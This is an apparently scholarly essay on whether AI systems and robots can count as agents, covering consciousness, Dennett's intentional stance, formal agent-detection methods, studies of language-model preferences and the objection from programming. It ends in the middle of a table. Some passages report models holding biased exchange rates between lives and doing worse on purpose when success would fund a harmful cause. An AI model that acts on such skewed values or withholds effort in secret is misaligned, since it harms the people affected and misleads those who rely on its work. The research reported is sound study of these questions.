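In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) rejects premise 3, disagreeing with Véliz about what a desire is. Both draw on David Hume's view that belief alone does not move people to act. Véliz takes this to mean that an agent needs feelings. Semler adopts a modern version in which a desire is whatever works with belief to produce action, whether or not it feels like anything. A teacher can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without feeling any longing for it. Some philosophers define desire by the pleasure of satisfying it, but Semler repeats a standard objection that if satisfying a desire causes the pleasure, the pleasure can't be the desire itself.

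Semler thinks a machine could want people to be well off and act on that desire without feeling anything for them. Véliz would say that the machine couldn't understand what it was doing, because understanding harm requires at least some acquaintance with pain. Semler replies that we understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus even though we can't imagine what its pain is like. The example supports Semler's view but doesn't settle the question, because everyone who understands why hurting an octopus is wrong has felt some pain. Semler concedes that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, and claims mainly to have shifted the burden of proof to those who think such a being is impossible.

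### What people do without thinking

People often act without attending to what they do. A man driving home while deep in conversation brakes, signals and changes gear, and may remember none of it. If asked why he braked, he could say that the car in front had slowed down. He acted for a reason, so an action doesn't require conscious attention.

Søvik defends his non-conscious robot with further cases. People with blindsight, who have no conscious experience of seeing, can find their way through a labyrinth and catch things thrown to them. Antonio Damasio and colleagues had people draw cards from one of two decks, following clues with a hidden pattern. After a while the players began to sweat just before they drew from the wrong deck. This started several minutes before they consciously worked out the pattern. Søvik thinks people could even respond to blame unconsciously. A husband whose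 wife has complained about the toilet seat may come to put it down without ever thinking about it.

But all of these people are conscious. The driver chose to go home, and the husband at some point heard the complaint. Semler distinguishes the claim that a particular exercise of agency needs consciousness from the claim that the capacity for agency does. Habits are strong evidence against the first claim but only suggestive evidence against the second, because perhaps only a being that is sometimes conscious can acquire habits that count as its actions.

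Søvik argues more ambitiously from physics, which he says gives strong though not conclusive support to the principle that every physical effect with a cause has a sufficient physical cause. On that principle, if consciousness is not physical, as he believes, it is not needed to move an arm. Evolution may have produced it as a by-product, like the red colour of blood. A robot with the right physical processes could therefore weigh alternatives, learn from praise and blame, and act without any conscious experience.

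This would defeat the objection from consciousness, but the pragmatist should not rely on it. Søvik's argument depends on a disputed theory of how mind and body are related, and the pragmatic stance is meant to do without one. He also rejects the view that inner states don't matter so long as the behaviour is right, because he thinks how we should treat machines depends on what is true of them. His robot has no unified subject, no thoughts that are about anything in the full sense, and no feelings when someone praises it. He therefore recommends distinguishing conscious from non-conscious versions of free will and responsibility. His robot does much of what a human agent does, but he doesn't claim that it is an agent in exactly the same sense.

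The example of an ordinary driver supports most of the pragmatist's case with fewer assumptions. We credit him with beliefs about the road because of what he noticed and how he responded, without first asking what he was experiencing. Semler makes the same point about beliefs that a person holds but isn't thinking about at the time. A traveller who packs her passport for a trip to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but having the belief needn't feel like anything.

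### What Wong requires

Practical reasons for treating something as an agent are not always reasons to think it is one. A gardener may find it useful to say that the roses want water, but that doesn't show that roses are agents. Wong complains that writers on artificial agents give ethical and practical reasons for calling them agents but rarely ask whether, or how, artificial agency is possible. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook on AI assumes from the start, without argument, that artificial systems act.

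Wong distinguishes two questions. The problem of action is whether a stretch of behaviour was something the system did or something that merely happened to it. The problem of agenthood is whether the system can act at all. Philosophers have mostly discussed the first, because they had healthy adult humans in mind, whose agency nobody doubts. With machines, the problem of agenthood has to be settled first. We could tell whether an output came from a program's learning or from a faulty circuit, but this wouldn't show that the program was active in any substantial sense. Similarly, the test with the sleeping patient can show what moved the robot, but calling the result an action assumes that the robot can act.

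To answer the question of agenthood, Wong requires evidence of two kinds together:

- **Behaviour:** the system is flexible and adaptive in ways that call for treating it as an agent.
- **Architecture:** something in its internal organisation could plausibly underpin a capacity to act.

Neither behaviour nor architecture is enough alone to judge agency. People who judge by behaviour see agency too readily. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that viewers attributed it even to moving geometric shapes. People who judge by architecture tend to require features that humans or animals happen to have, such as language or a central nervous system, without showing that these features are necessary. Wong also wants researchers to break general abilities down into specific ones. A person who converses well can usually reason and form abstractions too, and those narrower skills help explain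 the conversation.

Wong requires some plausible ground for agency inside the machine, but not consciousness, life or a humanlike brain, and expects that artificial agency might look very different from ours. Wong says that if we discovered a system had no such ground, we would stop calling it an agent, even if it had passed strict behavioural tests.

This last claim is convincing. If the care robot turned out to have no decision-making machinery, and a nurse in another building had been working it by remote control, its behaviour on the ward would be the same, but we would now say that the nurse had refused the second sleeping pill. The pragmatist can accept this, because how a thing works is evidence too. But then she can't rely solely on the parity argument's premise that we never inspect one another's minds.

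Wong reached a mixed result in applying the two requirements to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. It conversed well, and it seemed to have goals of a sort because OpenAI had trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system comes to favour outputs that earn reward. But it did poorly on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles, and researchers didn't understand how its training had produced its abilities. Later models have done much better on the first version of the puzzles, which weakens one of Wong's grounds for doubt about language models as a class. The requirement about architecture still has to be met, because better scores don't explain how the models solve the puzzles.

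### Functional agency and the full human sense

In *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, Misselhorn (2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. She counts a chess program as an agent because it picks out the information that matters to the game and chooses moves that suit its objective. A machine is a moral agent in her functional sense if it recognises the morally relevant aspects of a situation and applies the right norm to them. Full moral agents also have consciousness, intentionality and the capacity for critical reflection, which she finds only in humans so far. Her account therefore doesn't support a pragmatist who claims that machines are moral agents in the full human sense.

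Misselhorn also thinks that functional moral agency depends on humans. She imagines a chatbot that recognises when users are in a mental crisis and offers help. If humanity died out but the chatbot kept running, it would no longer be a moral agent, because nobody would be left to give it that status or to read the pixels on its display as words. The last human alive, by contrast, would still be a full moral agent.

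The example works well for the chatbot, which only exchanges words with people in distress, but less well for a care robot. In an empty hospital, the robot could still steer around the beds to reach its charger, and its movements would suit that goal as well as they did before, even with nobody there to interpret them. So Misselhorn may be right that a machine's words need readers, but it doesn't follow that everything a machine does needs an interpreter.

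### Which disputes remain

The pragmatist does not have to settle where human meaning came from. Our goals guide what we do, whether or not they derive from natural selection, and we rely on that when we treat one another as agents. She can also leave open whether a machine is conscious, as long as she asks only whether it acts and is willing to attribute beliefs and desires to it based on their role in its behavior.

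She only postpones some disputes. If Himma and Véliz are right about accountability, consciousness will matter again as soon as someone proposes to blame the robot. Even Behdadi and Munthe, who would rather discuss how far to include machines in practices that assume responsibility, would then have to explain what purpose blaming a robot serves. Wong's question about architecture can wait while the machine is being tested, but any conclusion that it is an agent remains provisional until someone answers that question.

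The pragmatist already takes a position on what minds are when she calls the robot's state a goal because of what causes it and what it does. She accepts a functional view of goals, which Searle denies, and rejects Véliz's claim that only a being that feels can have reasons. She can defend this position by pointing out that we identify the driver's beliefs and aims in the same way. But it is a view about part of what minds are, so she has to argue for it. Anyone who rejects it can agree with her about everything the robot does and still deny that it is an agent.

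## Agency as what makes behaviour predictable

The pragmatist calls a state of the care robot a goal because of its causes and effects. She still needs a way to tell when that description is correct, since people can describe almost anything as having a goal. Daniel Dennett proposed that a system has beliefs and desires if crediting it with them is a reliable way to predict its behaviour. If he is right, people can test whether a machine is an agent by predicting its behaviour this way and checking the results.

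### Three ways to predict a chess program

Suppose you are playing against a chess program and want to predict its next move. Dennett described three strategies, or stances, for doing this.

In the physical stance, you measure the electrical state of every component in the computer and use the laws of physics to work out which move will appear on the screen. This would give the right answer even if a chip were faulty, but it would take far longer than the game itself.

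In the design stance, you assume that a chess computer works as its makers intended and predict its moves from its program, ignoring the electronics. If the program looks six moves ahead, scores each position it could reach and plays towards the best one, you can predict its move by doing the same calculations. They would take far too long by hand, though, and a fault in the computer would make your prediction wrong.

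Predicting a move from the intentional stance takes a few seconds. You treat the program as a rational player and work out what it ought to believe, given the moves so far, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. It believes that your bishop is attacking its queen, and it wants to win. A rational player would save the queen, so you predict the program will. You don't need to know anything about the code or chips, but the prediction is riskier because a badly written program might leave the queen where it is.

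People predict one another in the same way. The porter's colleagues haven't studied his brain, but they expect him to steer round the wet patch because he can see it and doesn't want to slip. Dennett held that if the intentional stance reliably predicts a wide variety of a thing's behaviour, that thing is a believer in the full sense of the word. On his view, there is no further question of whether it really has beliefs, and it doesn't matter that a program's aims derive from its designers. The chess program does well by this standard only during a game, because it does nothing else.

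Papagni and Köszegi (2021), in *A Pragmatic Approach to the Intentional Stance*, argue more modestly that treating artificial agents "as if" they had intentions is the only workable way for non-experts to understand and predict them in everyday life. A patient can't read her care robot's code, but if she takes it to be trying to reach the kitchen, she can predict that it will wait for her to move her chair. Papagni and Köszegi think treating machines this way is ethical as well as useful, as long as the machine's design and workings are transparent.

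That is a good reason to talk about the robot's intentions, but it leaves open whether the robot has any. The engineer who wrote the code may not need to talk about them, and it would be odd if the robot were an agent for the patient but not for the engineer. To conclude that the robot is an agent, the pragmatist needs Dennett's stronger claim and a way to measure predictive success.

### Comparing a goal with a rule

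Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They left out the design stance and compared two kinds of description. To describe a system as a device is to give a rule for what it does in response to each input. To describe it as an agent is to name something it is trying to achieve, and predict that it will do whatever best achieves it. Orseau and colleagues took a set of possible rules and a set of possible goals, gave each member of a set a weight, and worked out how probable each set made the behaviour they observed. If "agent" and "device" start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

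P(agent) = G / (G + D),

where G is the probability that the goals gave to the behaviour and D is the probability that the rules gave to it.

A small made-up example shows how fast the evidence can mount up. A robot mouse is in a maze with cheese in one corner, and at each step it can go up, down, left or right. One observer assumes that it is trying to reach the cheese, and gives a probability of 0.9 to each of the ten steps it takes. Another assumes that it moves at random, and gives each step 0.25. For the whole path, their predictions are:

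- goal: 0.9^10, or about 0.35
- random movement: 0.25^10, or about 0.00000095

The path favours the goal by (0.9/0.25)^10, or about 366,000 to 1.

This is strong evidence only that the mouse isn't moving at random. Suppose a third observer thinks the mouse is following a fixed list of ten turns and also gives each step a probability of 0.9. The odds between the goal and list explanations are then 1 to 1, and watching the mouse repeat the same path a thousand times would not change them.

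Moving the cheese to another corner would test whether the mouse is pursuing a goal or following a fixed list of turns. Suppose the new route departs from the list at three steps. At each of these steps, the observer who believes in the list gives the listed turn a probability of 0.9 and divides the other 0.1 equally among the three remaining directions, so the turn towards the cheese gets about 0.033. The observer who believes in the goal gives that turn 0.9. If the mouse heads for the new corner, each step favours the goal by 27 to 1, and together they favour it by about 19,700 to 1. If the mouse runs to the old corner, the same odds favour the list.

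Even then, someone could suggest a better rule, such as "go wherever the smell of cheese is strongest". This rule predicts the new route as well as the goal does, until a wall is added so that the only way to the cheese leads away from the smell at first. Whether something counts as an agent therefore always depends on which other models are included in the comparison. Showing that a goal predicts a machine's behaviour better than a random model does is a very weak test.

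A critic could keep inventing rules for ever, but the rules would get longer, and Orseau and colleagues describe a weighting that penalises length. Each extra bit needed to state a rule halves its starting weight, so a rule that is 20 bits longer than its rival starts about a million times less likely. The penalty has a limit because one possible rule is a program that contains a planner and a goal. "Device" can therefore never fall further behind "agent" than the number of bits needed to describe the planner. Orseau and colleagues also considered penalising rules for computing time, but noted that this could penalise devices so heavily that everything looked like an agent. They suggested penalising complicated goals more heavily to compensate.

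They tried a simpler version on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons, and the possible rules told the triangle how to move given its last move and what was in front of it. The results were these:

| What the triangle did | Probability that it was an agent |
|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Almost 0 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Almost 0 |
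| Went straight to a balloon | 99.9% |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have done | Over 99.99% |
| Headed for one balloon, then changed to another | Almost 100% |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 8% |

The triangle that wasted 30 steps still counted as an agent because the model allows for mistakes. This partly answers Stephen Stich's objection that the intentional stance assumes people are rational when they often aren't. The triangle that changed its target counted as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues had included models that occasionally switch goals. Without those models, a rule explained its path better. The random triangle counted as a device, though neither kind of description predicted it well.

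### Changing what an action does

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agency using experiments that change a system's surroundings, such as moving the mouse's cheese. They propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy, or way of choosing what to do, if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets a price to make a profit would set a different one if it learnt that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not do anything different if the pipe were wider.

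Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

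and if it goes left, its chance is 0.30. Now the experimenters change the probabilities so that the cheese is usually on the left, and let the mouse learn this over repeated trials. If it starts going left, its choice depends on where the cheese is likely to be. Making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way should also make it switch.

The experimenters can also find out what the mouse wants. If they make its position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese, the mouse should stop adjusting to changes in the ice, because it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

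Kenton and colleagues see two advantages of their method over the calculation in *Agents and Devices*. When a system has only two possible actions, a rule for its behaviour is already so short that naming a goal can't shorten the description. And a method that considers only what a system actually does may mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent, because the rock's behaviour happens to be perfect for reducing the flow. The second criticism matters more to the pragmatist because, as the maze showed, only a change in circumstances can distinguish a goal from a rule that happens to serve it.

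The definition can be applied only if the experimenters can make the relevant changes and the system has some way to find out about them. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adds that the procedure gives different answers for two causal models of essentially the same mouse. It finds an agent only if the modeller includes separate variables for how each part of the situation works.

### The thermostat again

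We can predict that a thermostat will turn the heating on by saying that it "believes" the room is at 18 degrees and "wants" it to be at 20. Such predictions are right nearly every time. If predictive success makes something an agent, the thermostat seems to be one, and many people would take that as proof that the standard is too low.

A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees can be said to want that temperature, and a rock can be said to want to roll downhill. In a paper on agency, Abel, Barreto and colleagues cite a mathematical result that any behaviour is consistent with a goal that assigns every outcome a value of zero.

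Dennett answered that describing something as a believer has to yield predictions we didn't already have. He imagined someone saying that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The lectern does stay there, but everyone expected that anyway. The same is true of the rock. Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple and predict the same things. They contrast it with the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without searching ahead. Saying that this part wants to win at Go is much simpler than stating its rule, which is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

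The definition in *Discovering Agents* is stricter. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. Because the thermostat doesn't adapt to the change, it is not an agent by this definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They say much the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts to a changed environment but the finished policy usually doesn't.

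Another way to answer the objection from this example is to treat agency as a matter of degree. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* does this by scoring how accurately a goal predicts what a system does, rather than sorting systems into agents and non-agents. Dennett also thought that thermostats differ from us in degree. This seems the best reply. It lets a pragmatist say that the care robot is more of an agent than the thermostat, but she needs some other reason to draw a line between them.

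### Agency relative to a frame

The thermostat was an agent with its designers and not an agent without them. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every judgment of agency involves a choice of this kind. They start from four conditions, which they take largely from Barandiaran and colleagues. An agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. Abel and colleagues argue that none of the four can be settled by looking at the system alone:

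- A person feeling her way with a stick can be taken to end at her hand or at the tip of the stick.
- Whether a system is the source of its action depends on which causes we include in our model of it. Kenton and colleagues had already pointed out that their own method has this feature.
- Any system with outputs fits some goal, so we need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
- A program that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts. If only a change in the program itself counts, it is not.

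They call a set of such choices a reference frame, and conclude that a system is an agent only relative to one. The choice of frame can matter a lot for language-model agents. After training, the numbers inside the model stay fixed, so in one frame its policy never changes. But a user can tell the model that the button that used to book a ticket now cancels one, and see whether it stops pressing the button. In a frame that counts stopping as adapting, the model may pass the test that the thermostat failed.

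This does not necessarily make agency a matter of opinion. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the platform, and neither fact depends on what anyone thinks. Abel and colleagues go further and call the choice of frame arbitrary. Their examples show that people have to choose a frame, but not that all choices are equally good. They offer no formal proof of their claim, and they suggest that one could choose a frame by how well it predicts or explains behaviour, which would reintroduce Dennett's standard.

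The pragmatist thinks it is important to use the same frame for humans and machines. Someone who calls the care robot's designers the real source of what it does has drawn its boundary to include the people who made it what it is. By the same rule, the porter's boundary should include his parents and teachers. If we draw the porter's boundary at his body, we should draw the robot's at its casing. Whether the robot is an agent may depend on the frame, but changing the frame between the two cases would beg the question.

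The calculation in *Agents and Devices* also depends on what the observer believed at the start. Ten steps through the maze would convince an open-minded observer that the mouse has a goal, but an observer who started at a million to one against would still think it only about 27% likely. This kind of disagreement tends to shrink as more varied evidence comes in.

### Useful predictions and true descriptions

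A critic can say that the intentional stance may work just as well on something with no beliefs, because a false assumption can produce good predictions. For example, sailors can navigate by assuming that the sun goes round the earth.

Dennett answered that the stance is useful because it picks out real patterns in behaviour, and not only because we know too little physics to do without it. He imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from the particles involved. They would have no use for beliefs and desires, but he thought they would miss something real. A stockbroker can place the same order by telephone, by letter or by shouting across a room. These actions have almost nothing in common physically, and only someone who thinks of the broker as wanting to buy the shares can see the pattern that unites them.

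The reply answers the suggestion that beliefs are pure fiction, but a real pattern in something's behaviour doesn't show what produces it. When a nurse secretly works the care robot by remote control, an observer can predict the robot's behaviour very well by taking the intentional stance, but the goal belongs to the nurse. An observer who relied on prediction would correctly conclude that an agent was at work, but would mistake the robot for that agent.

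A follower of Dennett could fairly point out that the prediction fails as soon as somebody cuts the radio link. This suggests that "reliable" has to cover what a system would do in many circumstances that haven't come up. No one can test them all, so to trust that a robot will stay predictable in a new hospital, we need some idea of why it has been predictable so far, which means looking again at how it works.

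### Goals that fit together

Nicholas Shea's *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, a summary of his argument published in April 2026, compares two views of what it is for an AI system to have a goal. Instrumentalists, often following Dennett, think it consists in displaying a certain pattern of behaviour, while realists think it consists in having an actual internal representation that the system uses in its calculations.

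Instrumentalism guarantees that agents are somewhat coherent, because a system that kept undoing what it had done would show no pattern from which anyone could infer a goal. Realism does not guarantee this. A machine could contain real representations of several goals, be very good at working out how to achieve each of them, and still constantly defeat its own purposes.

Suppose the care robot puts off a patient's medicine to let him sleep, then wakes him a minute later for a routine blood-pressure check, although it ranks the medicine above the check. Each decision might make sense alone, but together they leave the patient awake and without his medicine. Shea's own example is a guest at a buffet who wants both to eat and to keep his friends' respect. He has to weigh these goals against each other in a fairly stable way to achieve much of either.

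Shea concludes that realists should add mechanisms for coherence to their account of agency. He treats agency as having several dimensions, including how sophisticated a system's ways of pursuing goals are and how sophisticated its ways of keeping those goals consistent are. The more complex the ways a system pursues its goals, the more it needs ways to keep them consistent. He doesn't require perfect coherence, since a good deal of incoherence is normal in people.

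This is a useful addition to Wong's demand that a machine's architecture contain something that could support agency. It also explains why a chess program can do so well with so little machinery, since its only goal is winning and it has hardly anything to reconcile. A language-model agent that has to handle a user's instructions, a company's rules and whatever it picked up in training has much more to reconcile.

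### Do language models have stable preferences?

If the robot prefers sleep to medicine, medicine to the check, and the check to sleep, its preferences form a cycle. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such cycles in 23 language models. They drew up 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and made the models choose between pairs. A system choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

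Mazeika and colleagues then tested whether a single scale of value could account for the choices. They gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, which allows for some inconsistency, and modelled the probability of choosing x over y as

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have averages 1 apart and spreads of 1, for example, the model should choose the better one about 76% of the time. The fit improved as models got larger. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the values were disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers concluded that value systems had emerged in these models in a meaningful sense.

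Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found much less stability. They gave five leading models survey questions about social and political attitudes and changed only the format, such as by reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of words. These trivial changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. They also report that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when a model could answer that it was indifferent.

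Part of the conflict comes from method. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent. Averaging can reveal a steady preference in noisy answers, but it also hides how easily a single choice flips, which matters to anyone trying to predict what a model will do next.

Work from 2026 supports both findings. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models rarely produced cycles in economic choices and always respected the rule that more is better, but it distinguishes this coherence from ignoring irrelevant features of a question. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compares 30 models choosing between short-term and long-term options. Changing the story around the choice shifted some models' choices by more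 than 20 percentage points and barely affected others. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), which draws on more than 1.2 million choices by five models in five settings, the overall ranking of 50 outcomes stayed mostly stable, but how much of one outcome a model would trade for another changed by large factors. Any prediction based on a model's preferences therefore has to take its setting into account. The same is true of people, though we would worry if a person's values changed this much between settings.

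Even a stable ranking might have little to do with what a model tries to achieve. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this on seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They worked out each model's ranking from its choices, and the rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices they had held back. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. In each prompt, they told the model that if its work won a competition, the sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which the model had ranked high in one version and low in the other. Other language models judged the work without being told which version it came from.

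The models' rankings of outcomes did not affect how well they wrote. Work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is no better than chance. The models were able to do better work, since they produced the winning piece 76.8% of the time when told how important it was to perform well, and they did worse when success would fund something harmful.

A good human translator does her best whoever benefits, and she is still an agent, so the result doesn't show that the models have no goals. It does show that the preferences they reveal in a questionnaire are a poor guide to how they work. Zhou and Ackerman describe related experiments by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice on donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks. Dennett's standard requires predictions that hold across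 many kinds of behaviour, and these preference rankings predict only some kinds. In the writing tasks, users' instructions were a much better guide to what the models did.

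## Free will and the objection that machines are programmed

A language model that writes equally well whichever cause its prize money would support seems to be just doing as it is told. Many people think this is true of every machine. They would say that when the care robot skips a sleeping patient's dose, it is only carrying out its makers' decision. They can grant that the robot has states that work like beliefs and goals and still object that none of its actions originate with it.

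### Johansson's question

Linda Johansson addressed this objection in "The Pragmatic Robotic Agent", a 2013 article in Techné, where she asked whether an action can originate in an artifact that a human has programmed. She clarified in her thesis of the same year, *Autonomous Systems in Society and War*, that the question is whether robots can have free will in the sense in which we take humans to have it when we hold them responsible in court. She argues that autonomy with respect to norms is crucial for robots' agency.

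Norm autonomy is the capacity to adopt, weigh, revise or reject norms, and not only to conform to them. If this capacity is what matters for agency, programmers can supply a robot's first rules without deciding everything it later does. Whether the robot is an agent would depend on what it can do with those rules.

The thesis treats free will separately from consciousness, which is the subject of the paper proposing a moral Turing test. This division makes sense because even if a robot passed such a test, people could still object that somebody else was responsible for its answers.

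Johansson also had a practical reason for asking. Much of her thesis is about military robots, and *Future of robot warfare poses ethical questions*, a news item from her university, KTH, describes a situation that worried her. To save money, one operator controls two drones instead of one. The operator has to decide very quickly, and people tend to rely on technology, so the operator easily leaves the decisions to the machine. If a drone then attacks the wrong people, someone will ask who chose the target.

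### What courts mean by acting freely

A court may refuse to enforce a contract to sell a house if the seller was a child, if the buyer had threatened the seller's family, or if the seller was so ill that he thought he was signing for a parcel. The judge considers capacity, coercion and understanding, not whether the state of the universe a thousand years ago already determined that the seller would sign. If determinism is true, it is true of every contract, so it can't help her tell valid contracts from invalid ones.

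List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, makes the same point about responsibility. No judge requires a defendant to have been able to break the laws of nature or to have controlled everything that formed his character. If judges required this, nobody would be legally responsible for anything.

Courts look for the ability to control one's actions, as the case of a sleepwalker shows. Bello, Licato and Bringsjord, in *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots*, recount how Kenneth Parks drove miles across town and made a fatal attack on his in-laws, apparently while asleep. Many people doubted his story, but careful investigation produced no better explanation, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld his acquittal. The philosopher Neil Levy's explanation is that consciousness makes information available throughout the mind, so that a person can check what he is doing against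 his reasons and his picture of himself, and stop, which Parks couldn't do. Testers could find out whether a machine can check and stop itself in this way without first deciding whether it feels anything, although Levy holds that responsibility requires consciousness.

Ordinary people seem to judge freedom in a similar way. In research by Andrew Monroe and colleagues, which Bello and colleagues describe, people judged how free a choice was by whether it was intentional, fitted the chooser's desires and was unconstrained. The same factors predicted whether they would blame the chooser. Many did not appeal to souls or breaks in the chain of causes.

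A sceptic about free will can say that the courts are wrong and that nobody in a deterministic world deserves punishment. This is a serious criticism of the courts, but it doesn't distinguish humans from machines. Johansson asked whether robots can be free in the sense that courts apply to humans, and if that sense is defective, it is defective for humans and robots alike.

### Operating a machine and programming it

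Susan Wolf's android looks like the clearest case of a machine that is not free, because its programmer has fixed its every choice and the thinking behind it. Wolf says the android may choose what it does, but only because someone programmed it to choose that way. She concludes that it is "only a vehicle for carrying out the plans" of its programmer.

*Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* contains a good reply. Wolf's programmer stays connected to the android and settles its responses day to day or moment to moment, so the programmer would always have to know what the android is seeing and hearing. That makes the android a remotely operated vehicle, like the ones people steer along the ocean floor, and its agency is its operator's agency. If it plays a cruel trick on you, you can properly resent the trick, because the operator played it. The same is true of the care robot that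 a nurse works by remote control. We can't conclude anything from Wolf's case about a machine whose programmer wrote the code and has no further involvement.

The programming objection has to cover that machine too. The same work sets it out as follows, where an agent with original agency is one whose acts start with it:

1. Necessarily, every agent has original agency.
2. Necessarily, anything that people design and program has only derived agency.
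3. Nothing with only derived agency has original agency.
4. Every machine must be designed and programmed.
5. So no machine can be an agent.

Premise 2 rests on the example of Ted, a paranoid survivalist who wants to kill anyone who enters his shack. He first rigs strings and pulleys so opening the door fires a gun. Later he builds an armed robot that scans faces, compares them with a list of friends and shoots anyone it can't match. The robot adds people to the list when it sees Ted open the door and talk to them normally, so the postman is safe. Then the postman falls ill and a substitute walks into the yard. If the robot shoots him, Ted should be sent to a secure hospital and the robot should be scrapped, just as if the strings had fired the gun. The conclusion is that the robot, like the strings, has no agency beyond Ted's.

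But deciding whom to lock up is deciding who is responsible. If Ted had trained a guard dog to attack strangers and it had killed the substitute, Ted would still be the one on trial, even though the dog did the killing. Ted's responsibility therefore doesn't show that the robot did nothing. The comparison with the dog doesn't show that the robot acted, either, because a dog has aims that Ted never gave it and the robot may not.

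Simon (2020) reports in *A Lack Intentionality of and Free Will in Robots* that Selmer Bringsjord has made the objection using a real robot called PERI. PERI grips a ball that represents the Earth. Holding the ball is moral and dropping it is immoral, and PERI's code and the people controlling it determine which it does. Bringsjord concludes that we should fear what some people may do with robots, not the robots themselves.

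This is a fair description of PERI, which had no view about the ball or the Earth. To extend the conclusion from PERI to every programmed robot, Bringsjord needs something like premise 2. If I close your hand around a ball and then prise it open, you haven't chosen to drop the ball, but it doesn't follow that humans can't choose.

Bringsjord, Bello and Licato set the metaphysics of freedom aside and asked what a robot would need in order to keep control of its own actions. They simulated a robot that has a duty to help injured comrades but is infected with a hacker's virus, which makes it attack a comrade whenever it forms the intention to help him. The simplest version of the robot could not resist the virus. It also drew the absurd conclusion from its own behaviour that it had intended to harm the person it intended to help. A version that could monitor whether its actions came from its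 own intentions, and could control them, foiled the attack.

Programmers wrote both versions of this robot, but only one version could resist the hacker. A judge similarly distinguishes between a person acting on his own intentions and a person acting under coercion. The programming objection, as it stands, would remove this distinction for machines, since under it the code that makes the robot help and the virus that makes it attack count as equally foreign to the robot.

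### Whose goals are they?

Popa defends a more moderate view in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. She accepts that some AI systems have a minimal kind of agency, but thinks that the goals they pursue belong to the people who research, design and approve them, and that more advanced agents, such as human adults, pursue their own goals.

Popa's main example is a program that monitors a user's mental health. It can learn to recognise warning signs that no one described to it. When the signs are unclear, it overestimates the risk of self-harm. To explain this, we have to mention that its designers wanted to encourage people to seek help. The program can set sub-goals, such as getting the user to call a helpline, but only to serve an aim that people chose. Popa cites a 2019 review which found that most approaches to machine autonomy did not show machines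 identifying their own goals. Language-model agents have since become much better at breaking a request into steps, though on her view these steps would still be sub-goals.

Popa contrasts this with animals. An animal's goals of survival and reproduction come from its biology, whether or not it can represent them, and no one set them. If engineers built artificial creatures that could reproduce, the engineers' plans would still explain why the creatures did so. For example, the engineers might have let them breed because it used fewer resources than building each generation from scratch.

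She is right that we often can't explain what a machine does without mentioning its designers. But asking whose goal something is can mean asking who chose it or whose behaviour it guides. Suppose a farmer has a son because he wants someone to take over the farm, and raises him to want that too. At forty, the son gets up at five to milk the cows. We can't fully explain this without mentioning his father, but the son does the milking, and he does it because he wants the farm to do well.

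Popa could answer that the son also has wishes his father never gave him, and that he could sell the farm. This is a good answer, because the son does differ from the monitoring program. The difference is in what he can now do about his goal, even though the goal came from someone else.

### Would a designed person be free?

Philosophers have tested whether determinism threatens human freedom by imagining people whose makers control or design them. We can use the same cases to compare people with machines.

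Derk Pereboom's best-known argument, in *Living Without Free Will* (2001), is about Professor Plum, who murders Ms White for selfish reasons. In every version, Plum wants to kill her, thinks about it and isn't acting on an irresistible urge. The versions differ only in what causes him to think so selfishly, and each has a rough counterpart among machines.

| What makes Plum reason selfishly | Nearest machine |
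|---|---|
| Neuroscientists manipulate him from moment to moment | Wolf's android |
| Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life | A robot running code that its makers wrote |
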